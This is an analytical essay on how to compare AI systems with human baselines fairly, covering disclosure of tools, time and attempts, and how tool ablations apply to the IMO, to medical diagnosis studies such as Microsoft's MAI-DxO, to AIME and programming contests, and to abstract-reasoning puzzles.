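Other perfect scores that year came from a much less formal test. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the problems to four models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported 42 points for each. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) points out that agents based on Anthropic's Claude did the grading, and that much of the press treated these results as equivalent to the two that the IMO's organizers graded. One of the four models was Anthropic's own, and McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that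 automated graders can recognize models from their own family and score them more favorably.

Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reports that Xiaohongshu plans to release the model, dots-note-3.0, openly. Outsiders could then check the company's claim more easily by running the model under stated conditions, although they would have to make sure that the released version had not since been trained on the 2026 problems.

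The best announced scores for 2024, 2025 and 2026 are 28, 35 and 42, but the conditions changed every year. In 2024, experts translated the problems into a formal language for Google DeepMind's systems, which then ran for two to three days. In 2025, the models read the official text and worked within the contestants' time limit. In 2026, the time limit was unspecified. The problems also vary in difficulty, and the volunteer grader considers an exact comparison between years essentially impossible. AI systems very probably did improve over this period, since the 2025 models scored higher with less time and no translation, but the three scores are a poor measure of how fast they improved.

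### What a report should contain

For the IMO, the human side of the audit is easy to fill in, and most of the gaps are on the AI side. On an ordinary benchmark, the human side is often as incomplete as the AI side. STREAM, a reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, covers both sides. It has 28 criteria, and a report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each.

A report earns half a point if it states only the time allowed and the resources available to participants in the human baseline. To earn the full point, it must also explain how the developers motivated participants and how long participants actually spent on a typical question. A separate criterion covers differences between the human test and the AI test, such as people answering only a random subset of the questions.

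The developer's report must include all of this, even if someone else collected the baseline years earlier. A company that quoted the MATH students' scores would have to mention that the students had one hour and no calculators, because readers can't tell that from a single bar labeled "human".

For the AI side, a report must at least describe the prompts, the tools, the harness and how answers were sampled. This includes any best-of-n selection, in which the system produces *n* attempts and submits only the one judged best. To earn a full point, the report must also state any limits on running time or tokens. Developers must either report results under major alternative conditions, such as different access to tools, or state that they ran no such tests. The 2026 IMO claims, as the press reported them, would not meet the minimum.

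McCaslin and colleagues want these details because poorly equipped human participants set the baseline too low, just as poor prompting makes a model look weaker than it is. In their field, a low baseline overstates the model's risk. In advertising, the same mistake makes a product look better, so the developer has less reason to correct it. It therefore helps to know which result the developer would prefer.

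McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM for benchmarks in chemistry and biology, though they expect much of it to apply to other subjects. A more important limit is that it grades the reporting and not the test, so a developer can earn full marks for disclosing an unfair baseline. In one of their examples of exemplary reporting, an invented developer generates five responses to each question and keeps the highest-scoring one. In another, 15 invented experts take a test in a single eight-hour allowance, with no mention of second attempts. Comparing the developer's result with the experts' would still be uneven.

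### An audit sheet for published claims

The following sheet combines Tao's list with the most relevant parts of STREAM.

| Item | For the people | For the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Wording, language, questions left out | The same, plus any translation or reformatting |
| Time | Time allowed and time spent | Running time, token limit, computing power |
| Tools and references | What they could use, and whether they knew how | Every tool in the harness, stored documents, internet access |
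| Help | Teammates, coaching, clarifications | Parallel copies, other models, hints in the prompt, human intervention |
| Attempts | Answers per question | Solutions generated, and who or what chose between them |
| Effort | Pay, bonuses, signs of carelessness | Work on prompts and harness before the test |
| Grading | Who graded, and whether they knew whose work it was | The same |
| Publication | Who set the conditions and when; whether all scores are public | The same, plus any models or runs left out |

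An empty cell for tools is mild evidence that the AI system had them. "No tools or internet" takes only four words and makes a result more impressive, so a developer who could truthfully write it has good reason to. An empty cell is not proof that the system had the aid in question, since developers may also leave things out because of trade secrets, lack of space or carelessness. An empty cell for computing power is weaker evidence, because companies rarely publish that information.

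How much an empty cell matters depends on the claim. If a company claims only that its system can produce correct proofs of IMO problems by any means, the published proofs provide most of the evidence, and a reader mainly needs to know that no person helped and that the system did not copy the solutions. If the company claims that its model reasons as well as a gold medalist, the reader needs the entries for tools, help and attempts. A claim that the system could do a mathematician's job would need a different test. Riehl notes that a research problem can take nine years, compared with nine hours for the IMO.

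A reader can then rewrite the headline to match the record. "AI wins gold at the Math Olympiad" might become "An experimental OpenAI model reached the gold-medal threshold within the contestants' time limit, using an undisclosed amount of computing power and, according to the company, no tools."

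## Separating the effect of the tools from the rest of the gap

An audit can show that an AI system had tools and the people did not, but not how many points the tools added. Measuring that requires rerunning the test with different equipment. The full design has four conditions, all using the same set of questions. Each symbol below is the average score in one condition.

| | Without tools | With tools |
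|---|---|---|
| People | H0 | H1 |
| AI system | A0 | A1 |

H0 is the human score without tools, H1 is the human score with tools, and A1 is the AI system's score with tools. Comparisons that give tools only to the AI system measure A1 − H0. For example, *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (2025) uses 110 cases of rare disease to test an AI system that could retrieve medical knowledge from a linked database against nine clinicians who had no reference works or tools.

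### Two ways to split the gap

Adding and subtracting A0 leaves the headline gap unchanged but divides it into two parts:

A1 − H0 = (A1 − A0) + (A0 − H0)

A1 − A0 is a tool ablation on the AI system. A0 − H0 is the lead it would have if neither side had tools. The same step with H1 gives a different division:

A1 − H0 = (A1 − H1) + (H1 − H0)

Here A1 − H1 is the AI system's lead when both sides have tools, and H1 − H0 is what people lost by working without them.

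On the savings question, the student scores 54.4% by hand (H0) and 100% with a calculator (H1), while the AI system scores 43.5% without tools (A0) and 80% with Python (A1). The headline gap (A1 − H0) is 25.6 points in the system's favor.

- Taking Python away from the system splits the gap into 36.5 points for the tool and −10.9 for the rest.
- Giving the student a calculator splits it into 45.6 points for the tool and −20 for the rest.

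Both calculations show that the student would outscore the system if they had equal access to tools. Their estimates of the tools' effect differ because one measures how much Python helps a system that gets a fifth of the set-ups wrong (36.5 points), and the other measures how much a calculator helps a student who gets none wrong (45.6 points). Both effects are larger than the whole gap, so a claim such as "tools explain 60% of the lead" is ambiguous unless its author says which calculation it comes from.

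The claim under test determines which split to use. An employer needs A1 − H1, and so does a researcher testing whether each side can set up the problem. A researcher testing careful arithmetic needs A0 − H0.

A tester may also want to know which side benefits more from tools. The difference in benefit is

(A1 − A0) − (H1 − H0),

which is 36.5 − 45.6, or −9.1 points, in the savings example. Setting the two splits equal to each other and rearranging shows that this is the same as (A1 − H1) − (A0 − H0), the change in the AI system's lead when both sides receive tools. The system goes from 10.9 points behind to 20 points behind. If the difference in benefit is zero, the two splits agree and it doesn't matter which one a tester uses.

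Measuring the difference in benefit takes more data than measuring a lead, because the difference combines the errors of four scores and a lead combines only two. If each score has a standard error of 5 points and the errors are independent, a lead has a standard error of about 7 points and the difference in benefit has one of 10, so its 95% confidence interval extends about 20 points either way. Using the same questions in every condition helps, because an unusually hard question lowers all four scores together.

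An AI system can attempt the same question with and without tools, starting each time with an empty context. A person who has attempted a question by hand will already have seen it when they retry it with a calculator, so the tester can divide the questions into two sets and let half the participants use tools only on the first set and the other half only on the second.

### Ceilings

The student with a calculator scores 100%, so a better tool couldn't raise her score. A ceiling like this can make a tool look less useful than it is, and it affects whichever side starts closer to the maximum score.

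The choice of units can also change the answer. The student gains more points from her calculator than the system gains from Python, but both scores rise by the same factor, 1.84. The calculator removes all of the student's errors, while Python removes about 65% of the system's. A claim that a tool "helps people more than AI" should therefore hold under more than one measure, and a tester who expects high scores should add harder questions before collecting data.

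Floors cause the reverse problem. If the questions are so hard that people fail them with or without a reference book, H1 − H0 will be close to zero, even though the book might help a lot on ordinary work.

### When nobody ran one of the conditions

Published comparisons rarely include all four conditions. A reader can still draw some conclusions by assuming that tools do not lower scores, so that A1 is at least A0 and H1 is at least H0.

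If H1 is missing, the AI system's lead over people with tools is at most the headline gap. That lead disappears only if tools would raise the people's score by as much as the whole gap. If A0 is missing, the system's lead without tools is also at most the headline gap, and how much its tools contributed is unknown.

Some studies compare only an AI system without tools (A0) and people with tools (H1). If the AI system wins, it would also win on equal terms, because A1 ≥ A0 > H1 ≥ H0. This is the most persuasive evidence a two-condition study can provide that an AI system outperforms people. If the people win, we can't tell from the result who would win on equal terms.

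The assumption that tools do no harm is usually reasonable, but it can be wrong. The system in the earlier example lost 10 points by writing faulty code, and a doctor could do worse by trusting a misleading search result.

### Microsoft's diagnostic orchestrator

In June 2025, Microsoft announced that its Diagnostic Orchestrator, MAI-DxO, had correctly diagnosed up to 85% of a set of very difficult medical cases. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reports that this was more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians.

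In the technical account, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Nori, Daswani and colleagues turned 304 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive exercises. The test-taker sees a summary of two or three sentences, then asks questions and orders tests before committing to one diagnosis. A language model with the full case file answers the requests. Another marks the diagnosis on a five-point scale, where 4 or 5 counts as correct. Physicians and AI systems went through the same exercise.

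In MAI-DxO, a single language model plays a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of likely diagnoses, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one watches costs, and one checks the panel's work for consistency. In the ensemble, which is the most accurate version, several panels work on the case independently and another panel picks the final diagnosis.

| Test-taker | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
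|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians without outside resources | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| OpenAI's o3 with a plain prompt | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 as one panel, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| o3 as an ensemble of panels | 85.5% | $7,184 |

If orchestration counts as the tool, plain o3 is A0 and the ensemble is A1. The headline gap between the ensemble and the physicians is 65.6 percentage points. Plain o3 leads the physicians by 58.7 points, and orchestration adds the other 6.9, about a tenth of the gap. The panel contributes 3.3 of those 6.9 points, and combining several panels contributes 3.6. For o3, the panel's gain in accuracy was not statistically significant, but the ensemble's was.

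A ceiling effect may be hiding some of the benefit of orchestration. MAI-DxO raised accuracy by 11 points on average across models from several companies, and Nori and colleagues attribute the smaller gains of OpenAI's reasoning models to their high starting scores. Plain o3 got 21.4% of the cases wrong. The ensemble cut that error rate by about a third, although this gain was small compared with the gap between o3 and the physicians.

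The panel also made a bigger difference to cost. Plain o3 spent more than two and a half times as much per case as the physicians did, but a cheaper configuration of the panel reached 79.9% accuracy at $2,396 per case, less than the physicians spent. Ordering more tests therefore can't be the main explanation for the AI's lead over the physicians.

#### What the physicians and the models could look up

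Nori and colleagues told the physicians not to use search engines, language models or other online medical sources. They explained that a physician could have found the answer by searching, because the case reports are online, and that some search engines now show AI-generated summaries that might give hints. They also wanted to measure the physicians' "intrinsic diagnostic capabilities". King and Nori add that the physicians had no colleagues or textbooks to consult either, and describe this as a fair comparison with "raw human performance".

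The models very probably had no search either, though Nori and colleagues never say so outright. They describe no search tool, and the prompt for plain o3 allows only questions, tests and a diagnosis. They also held back the 56 newest cases, partly to check whether the models had memorized published answers, which would be of little use if the models could look the answers up.

The rule was reasonable for a claim about unaided ability, and the relevant figure for that claim is plain o3's lead of 58.7 points. The ensemble's extra 6.9 points don't belong in that comparison because the physicians could not confer in panels. The study did not test physicians with their usual resources, which is the most important condition for a claim about medical practice. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that physicians are normally free to use search engines and textbooks and to consult colleagues.

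#### Two mismatches in the numbers

The physicians' 19.9% comes from the 56 newest cases, while the AI scores in the table cover all 304. This difference matters little. Nori and colleagues report that the AI systems tended to do better on the 56 than on the full set. MAI-DxO with o3 scored 83.9% on the 56, according to an appendix, so the gap on the same cases is 64 points.

The physicians' effort is harder to judge. They had no time limit but were asked to complete as many cases as possible. They averaged 36 cases each and 11.8 minutes per case, or about seven hours in total. They might have done better with fewer cases and more time for each, but the study didn't test this. Even the best physician scored 41%, below the 49.3% that OpenAI's older GPT-4o scored with a plain prompt.

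### Giving physicians their usual resources

Other medical studies did let the doctors in their baseline use search and reference works. These studies tested older models, so their AI scores are weak evidence about current systems, but their estimates of how much the tools raise a doctor's score should stay useful for longer.

#### Search on the same kind of case

*Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2023) tested a Google model on 302 cases from the same journal series. The model and the physicians saw the whole case at once and wrote a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of up to ten possible conditions. For each case, two physicians from a group of 20 internists first made a list without help. One then revised their list using search engines and other standard resources, while the other could also use the model.

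| Test-taker | Correct diagnosis anywhere in the list | Correct diagnosis at the top |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians without help | 33.6% | 15.9% |
| Clinicians with search | 44.5% | 24.3% |
| Clinicians with the model | 51.8% | 25.2% |
| Model alone | 59.1% | 29.2% |

This study tested clinicians without search (H0), clinicians with search (H1) and the model without search (A0), but not the model with search. The model led unaided clinicians by 25.5 points and clinicians with search by 14.6, so 10.9 points, or 43% of its lead over unaided clinicians, came from denying them their usual resources. When only the first diagnosis on each list counted, search cut the model's lead from 13.3 points to 4.9, a 63% reduction.

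The score for the top diagnosis is probably the fairer of the two, because a longer list is more likely to include the right answer. The prompt asked the model for at least ten diagnoses, while the clinicians' lists had a median length of six without help and seven with search.

The benefit of search is uncertain for two reasons. First, clinicians always worked unaided first, so the 10.9 points include whatever they gained from a second look at the case, which took them about seven minutes. A group that took the second look without any tools would have isolated this effect. Second, the search group started from a higher level. According to specialist raters, 37% of its unaided lists contained the correct diagnosis, compared with 29% of the other group's. The 10.9 points were calculated from the combined figure of 33.6%, so the search group probably gained less than that.

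The people had the advantage of seeing the images and laboratory tables that came with each case, while the model received only the main text. McDuff and colleagues say that nobody knows how much the images and tables would have helped the model.

Training data might have helped the model instead, since some of the older cases overlapped with text it had learned from. On a much smaller set of newer cases with no overlap, the model still led clinicians with search by 9.2 points for the whole list and 6.2 for the top diagnosis.

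#### A crossing that depends on the baseline

In *A phenotype-based AI pipeline outperforms human experts in differentially diagnosing rare diseases*, Mao, Huang and colleagues (2025) had 50 specialists in China diagnose 75 hospital cases, first from their own knowledge and then with outside help. Their first three suggestions included the correct disease in 46.8% of cases unaided and 51.1% with help. A 2023 version of GPT-4, given the patients' records, scored 50.7%.

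GPT-4 therefore scores above the unaided baseline and just below the equipped one, so its result could be reported as either a win or a loss. Neither claim would be well supported, because GPT-4's 95% confidence interval runs from 40% to 61.3% and includes both human scores. The comparison also depends on the scoring method. If only the first suggestion counts, GPT-4 scores 37.3%, below even the unaided specialists' 40.7%.

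The team's own system, PhenoBrain, did beat the equipped specialists, with 61.3%, but it also had help. People had picked out the patients' symptoms from the records, and it chose only among diseases that the relevant hospital department would treat. Removing that restriction lowered its score by 2.6 points, to 58.7%.

#### A model without tools against physicians with them

In the best-known trial of this kind, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 US physicians one hour to work through up to six cases in late 2023. All of them could use their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate, so none were unaided. A random half could also use GPT-4. Graders who did not know which group an answer came from scored the reasoning as well as the diagnosis.

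The median score was 74% for physicians with their usual resources and 76% for those who also had GPT-4. After allowing for differences between physicians, the estimated benefit was 2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion* points out that this interval excludes a large benefit but not a modest one, so it doesn't show that GPT-4 was useless to physicians.

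GPT-4 on its own scored 92%, an estimated 16 points above the physicians with their usual resources. This compares A0 with H1, so the physicians had the advantage in equipment. If their resources did not lower their scores, GPT-4 would also have outscored physicians without any. The trial cannot show by how much, because it did not measure how much the resources added. The 16-point estimate is also imprecise, with an interval from 2 to 30 points, because GPT-4 answered only six cases, three times each.

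GPT-4 working alone had the advantage of a prompt that the researchers had refined over several rounds. The physicians with GPT-4 wrote their own prompts, and 5 of the 25 had never used the chatbot before. Goh and colleagues suggest that training in prompting might help. Whatever the cause, the physicians with GPT-4 scored only 76%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The benefit measured by H1 − H0 therefore depends on how well people use a tool, and practice could increase it.

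#### Later models and a real ceiling

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, gave the same six cases to o1-preview, which OpenAI had released that September. The model answered each case only once, which is very little data. It scored 97%, compared with the physicians' 74% from the earlier trial. The estimated lead was 20.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.4 to 40.9, so it falls just short of statistical significance by the usual standard.

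These cases are also now too easy to show how much tools help. Search could raise o1-preview's score by at most 3 points, but it could raise the physicians' score by up to 26. An experiment that gave search to both would probably show a larger gain for the physicians, even if the model were much better at using it.

The same team tested o1-preview on five cases about managing patients' treatment, which left plenty of room for higher scores. It scored 86%, against 42% for GPT-4 and 34% for physicians with their usual resources. The human scores appear to come from *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a trial with 92 physicians, half of whom had no access to GPT-4. The 44-point difference between the two models shows that a result about one model can quickly become outdated.

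Reusing human scores saves a lot of money, but it can weaken the comparison. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, graders marked human and GPT-4 answers together without knowing the source. For o1-preview, the graders scored only the model's new answers, and the researchers compared those scores with the old human ones, so any change in how strictly the graders marked would look like a difference in ability.

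Brodeur and colleagues avoided this problem in a further experiment on 79 emergency-room patients, in which graders could rarely tell human and AI answers apart. At the first assessment, o1 gave an exact or very close diagnosis in 65.8% of cases, compared with 54.4% and 48.1% for two experienced physicians. The physicians worked only from the patient's record, so their results are closer to an unaided baseline. A 2026 report by Medical Brief, a South African news site, gives what appear to be updated figures from this research: 67% for o1 and 50% to 55% for the physicians. With more information about the patient, o1 reached 82% and the physicians 70% to 79%, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

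### Estimating the missing condition in Microsoft's study

None of these studies has all four conditions for one AI system.

| Study and AI system | H0 | H1 | A0 | A1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nori and colleagues, o3 and MAI-DxO | 19.9% | – | 78.6% | 85.5% |
| McDuff and colleagues, Google model, whole list | 33.6% | 44.5% | 59.1% | – |
| Mao and colleagues, GPT-4, first three suggestions | 46.8% | 51.1% | 50.7% | – |
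| Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 | – | 74% | 92% | – |
| Brodeur and colleagues, o1-preview, diagnostic cases | – | 74% | 97% | – |

The two estimates of H1 − H0, 10.9 and 4.3 points, still provide a rough check on Microsoft's result. On the 56 shared cases, outside resources would have to add 64 points to the physicians' score to close the gap, and nothing in the other studies suggests that search and reference works could do that. MAI-DxO would almost certainly still have outscored the generalist physicians if the physicians had been allowed to look things up.

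The "more than four times" claim is much less secure. If search had added 10.9 points, the physicians would have scored 30.8%, and the ensemble's 85.5% would be 2.8 times as high. A ratio with a small denominator changes a lot when the denominator moves by a few points, so the difference in points is safer to quote.

Borrowing an estimate in this way has limits. McDuff and colleagues showed clinicians the whole case, whereas Microsoft's physicians had to decide what to ask and which tests to order. A reference book might help more with those decisions. Consulting colleagues could help more than any book, since a generalist would normally refer many of these patients to a specialist. Choosing the human group includes deciding whether to compare the AI system with one doctor or a team.

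Microsoft could have tested physicians with online access despite the risk that they would find the answers. Goh and colleagues avoided that risk by using unpublished cases. McDuff and colleagues allowed search on published cases from the same journal as Microsoft's, and their clinicians still missed the diagnosis more than half the time, so they can't have found the answer very often. A stricter option would be to give physicians an offline library of textbooks and reference articles without the case reports. Giving o3 the same library as a search tool would show whether it or the physicians gained more from it.

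## Testing with and without code, calculators and written working

The physicians got more information from search engines and textbooks but still had to make the diagnosis themselves. Code can change a test more, because a program sometimes carries out the step that the examiners wanted to assess.

### A search program on a by-hand exam

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) gives school students three hours for 15 problems, without calculators. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. One of the hardest problems of 2025 asked, in effect, how many ordered triples of whole numbers from 1 to 729 have cubes that add up to a multiple of 2,187. Since 729 is 3⁶ and 2,187 is 3⁷, a student can get there by thinking about divisibility by 3:

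1. A cube leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 8 on division by 9. Three cubes can therefore add up to a multiple of 9 only if all three numbers are multiples of 3, or exactly one is.
2. If exactly one is, it can stand in any of 3 places and take 243 values, and one of the other two numbers can take 486. A further argument about remainders shows that exactly one value of the last number then works. That makes 3 × 243 × 486 = 354,294 triples.
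3. If all three are multiples of 3, dividing each by 3 produces a smaller version of the same problem. Repeating the argument gives another 531,441 triples.
4. The total is 885,735. The exam asked for the last three digits, 735.

A Python program needs none of this, because it can cube the 729 numbers, record the remainders on division by 2,187, and count the combinations that add up correctly. Even a crude program that tries all 387 million triples would finish. In the savings question, Python did the arithmetic, but the model still had to set up the problem. This problem is easy to set up for anyone who can run such a search, and it is hard only because the students cannot run one.

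Epoch AI uses the problem as an example in *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*, a report commissioned by xAI, the developer of Grok 4. No model had solved it at the time, although a short script could have. Epoch AI criticized xAI for publishing scores with Python on the AIME and on the HMMT, a similar contest run by Harvard and MIT students. Problems in both contests are meant to be solved by hand, and their writers do not try to keep them difficult for programmers.

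OpenAI was more careful when it announced o4-mini in April 2025. It reported 92.7% on AIME 2025 without tools and 99.5% with Python, but acknowledged that a computer makes the exam easier and warned against comparing the second figure with scores of models that had no tools. Python access raised the score by 6.8 of a possible 7.3 points. The two versions of that year's exam had 30 problems in total, so o4-mini made about two mistakes per run without tools and one mistake in every six or seven runs with Python.

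OpenAI's warning applies equally to comparisons with students. Their results are an unaided baseline, so the matching figure for o4-mini is 92.7%.

The AIME is also of little use for ranking models when they can use Python. In a chart from OpenAI, four of its models (o3, o4-mini and the openly released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b) score between 97.9% and 99.5% on AIME 2025 with tools. The same four range from 71.5% to 83.3% on a difficult subset of GPQA without tools. The model that comes last on GPQA, gpt-oss-20b, comes second on the AIME. The two tests cover different subjects, though, so Python may not fully explain these differences.

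Even without Python, a model's score may not reflect mathematical insight alone. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) noted that students did better on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024, while the models they tested did worse. They suggest that the models may have seen some of the 2024 problems in training. A tester who wants to exclude code should therefore use new questions. If any test-taker will have code, it also helps to have a programmer try to solve each question by brute force, and to report separate results for the questions where this works.

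### Programming contests, where people have the computer

In programming contests, it is usually the human side that can run code. Contestants on Codeforces, a website that hosts regular contests, write and test programs on their own computers before submitting them to an automatic judge. The site rates contestants and problems on the same scale. If a contestant has rating *r* and a problem has difficulty *d*, her chance of solving it is

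1 / (1 + 10^((*d* − *r*)/400)).

She has an even chance when the two numbers are equal and a 91% chance when her rating is 400 points higher.

OpenAI reported a rating of 2719 for o4-mini with a terminal, which lets a model compile and run programs. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested the model without a terminal on problems from Codeforces and other leading contests, and reported much lower ratings.

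| Version of o4-mini | Attempts per problem | Terminal | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium reasoning effort | 1 | No | 1793 |
| Medium reasoning effort | 10 | No | 2334 |
| High reasoning effort | 1 | No | 2116 |
| OpenAI's own test | Several | Yes | 2719 |

The ten-attempt rating is 385 points below OpenAI's figure. Zheng and colleagues conjecture that the terminal explains most of this remaining gap. They say a model could use it to catch syntax errors and run the sample inputs that come with each problem. The model could also write a slow but reliable program and check its fast one against it on thousands of small cases, or compute the answers to small cases and look for a pattern.

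These are good reasons to expect a benefit, but the subtraction does not measure it, because the two tests differed in more than the terminal. With one attempt, high effort scored 323 points above medium effort. If OpenAI used high effort, and if that advantage held over ten attempts, the terminal would account for only 62 of the 385 points. Zheng and colleagues also say that some technical reports assume infinite typing speed, which adds 200 to 300 points, and they remove this advantage from their own ratings. If OpenAI's figure included it, the terminal might account for none of the gap. But if OpenAI allowed fewer than ten attempts, the terminal may have added more than 385 points.

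Extra attempts also complicate the comparison because, like a terminal, they reduce the effect of a model's mistakes. When a model has ten attempts and only the best one counts, the judge's hidden tests filter out its mistakes. A terminal lets the model find many of those mistakes itself, so it probably helps a model with one attempt more than a model with ten. To separate the two effects, a tester would need to run all four combinations of one or ten attempts, with and without a terminal, at the same effort and on the same problems.

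#### When the model is the unaided side

Without a terminal, o4-mini had fewer tools than the people it was rated against. Zheng and colleagues also compared 125 failed submissions by o3-mini, again without a terminal, with 125 by people of similar rating. The model's submissions failed on the problem's own sample inputs in 45 more cases than the human ones did. People can run the samples first and would rarely submit a program that failed them, so the missing terminal may explain part of this difference.

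The model also made 34 more errors in the logic of its algorithms, while people made 25 more errors in implementing theirs. Zheng and colleagues treat the model's extra logic errors as real conceptual mistakes. Some may still reflect a difference in tools, because a person can run a wrong idea on a sample test, see it fail and discard it before submitting.

Running code is part of the expected solution to some problems. In one, the solver must determine who wins a game in which two players take turns repainting a row of colored cells. In the solution that Zheng and colleagues describe, the solver uses a program to evaluate short rows, notices that the values eventually repeat every 34 cells, and extends the pattern to rows of up to half a million cells. A contestant who could not run code would have to work out the values for short rows by hand.

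A model may also perform worse when it loses a tool it had in training. Without a terminal, o4-mini at high effort made an unusually large number of compilation errors. Zheng and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to rely on a compiler to catch them. Testing such a model with and without the tool measures how much the tool helps a model trained to use it. A model trained without a compiler might make fewer of these errors unaided.

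The summary of *LiveCodeBench Pro* attributes high scores largely to precise implementation and tools, "not superior reasoning". The claim about tools rests on the uncertain subtraction. The paper has better evidence of a limit in reasoning, since no model solved any problem in the hardest category and ten attempts did not help o4-mini there. But that result also comes from models without terminals, and much stronger models have appeared since.

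#### The 2025 ICPC

In the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), both the human teams and the AI systems have a computer. At its World Finals, teams of three university students share one machine for five hours. In September 2025, the best human team solved 11 of the 12 problems. OpenAI reported that its models had solved all 12, and Google DeepMind reported 10 for a version of Gemini. Google DeepMind said that several copies of its model wrote solutions, ran them in terminals and built on one another's attempts.

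The students, like Gemini, could compile and test their programs, so the comparison avoids the main objection to AIME scores obtained with Python. It also avoids the opposite problem, where the model cannot run the sample tests. The equipment still differed, because three students had to share one keyboard, while each copy of Gemini could have its own terminal.

Medal-level results also don't always show how many attempts a system needed. *Humanity's Last Code Exam* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini reached medal level on problems from past ICPC finals and the International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students. Their single-attempt success rates were relatively low.

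### Abstract puzzles and the rules behind the answers

Giving a model Python does not always raise its score. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, used 480 puzzles built around simple ideas such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". Each puzzle shows a few colored grids before and after a transformation, and the test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

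The models saw the grids either as images or as text, with a number for each color. They attempted the puzzles with and without Python. The human scores came from an earlier study in which people saw images and drew their answers with an editing tool.

| Correct answers, one attempt | Text | Text with Python | Images | Images with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 77.1% | 75.6% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
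| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 60.4% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 55.0% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| People | – | – | 73.0% | – |

When the puzzles were presented as images, Python raised o3's score fivefold. Beger and colleagues report that the models struggled to determine even the size of a grid and used image-processing programs to compensate. As in the letter puzzles with a shuffled alphabet, Python may be removing an obstacle unrelated to what the puzzles test. Even with Python, o3 described the intended rule in 40% of the image puzzles but drew the right grid in only 29.2%.

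On text, all three models scored slightly lower with Python. The differences for o3 and Gemini could be chance, as each model answered each puzzle once. Claude's drop is harder to attribute to chance, because when Beger and colleagues rescored the answers to accept correct grids in the wrong format, Claude scored 72.5% without Python and 59.2% with it. Readers can fill in missing conditions by assuming that tools do no harm, but that assumption fails in at least one case.

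More unusually, the researchers examined the reasons for correct answers by asking each model to state its rule in words. They sorted the rules into those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted the examples in some other way, and those that were wrong. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to return the color in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the least frequent numbers, sort them and return the second smallest, which gave the right answer only because of how the colors happened to be numbered.

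With text and Python, about 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% of people's, or 9% if we leave out human rules that the researchers could not classify. A model may not have followed the rule it stated, but in more than 90% of the cases the researchers checked, the stated rule matched the grid the model produced.

Python does not seem to cause these shortcuts, since the share for o3 was slightly higher without it, at about 32%. Many of the shortcuts relied on the numbers that stood for colors, which people looking at images never saw. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people might use similar shortcuts if given the puzzles as text, and that nobody has tested this.

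With text and Python, o3 answers 75.6% of the puzzles correctly, and people answer 73%. If we count only correct answers that come with the intended rule, o3 drops to 55% and people drop to between 54% and 68%, depending on how many of the unclassified rules were sound. o3's 2.6-point lead then becomes anything from a 1-point lead to a 13-point deficit.

The stricter count is more relevant to a claim about humanlike abstraction. If the claim is only that the system produces correct grids, an unusual rule that works is not a problem, although it may fail on the next puzzle.

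### Written working as an affordance

Without Python, a reasoning model can still write many thousands of words of working before it answers, and this changes what "by hand" means.

In one HMMT problem, contestants must find the probability that a line through two random points in a regular hexagon crosses a pair of opposite sides. The official solution starts with an easier problem about triangles, uses the result to solve one about rectangles, and then solves the hexagon. According to Epoch AI, Grok 4 set up coordinates and worked through a quadruple integral. The method is sound, but a student in the contest would probably not have had time for it. Grok 4 could not use Python, but it still did not have to find the shortcut that students need because of the time limit.

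A tester can also vary how much working a model writes. In LiveCodeBench Pro, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a rating of 804 with its reasoning mode off, using an average of about 3,600 tokens per problem, and 992 with it on, using about 19,100. Even with the mode off, it had room for a good deal of working, so a "non-reasoning" score is closer to that of a person with one sheet of paper than to that of a person answering on sight. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) tests the effect of working more directly by treating the scratchpad as a separate tool in the harness and comparing results with and without it.

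More written working does not always improve a model's results. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple gave models with and without a reasoning mode the same total number of tokens and compared them on puzzles of increasing size. The models without the mode did as well or better on the smallest puzzles, those with it did better on medium-sized ones, and both kinds failed completely on the largest.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

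That last finding started a public argument in June 2025. The best-known puzzle in the study was the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 31 for five disks and 255 for eight. The models had to list every move and could not run code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, but reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight.

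Shojaee and colleagues conclude that the models have a basic limit in reasoning. They defend the ban on tools by comparing it to a calculus exam, where the teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student understands. They add that programs for these puzzles probably appear in the models' training data, so a correct program would reveal little.

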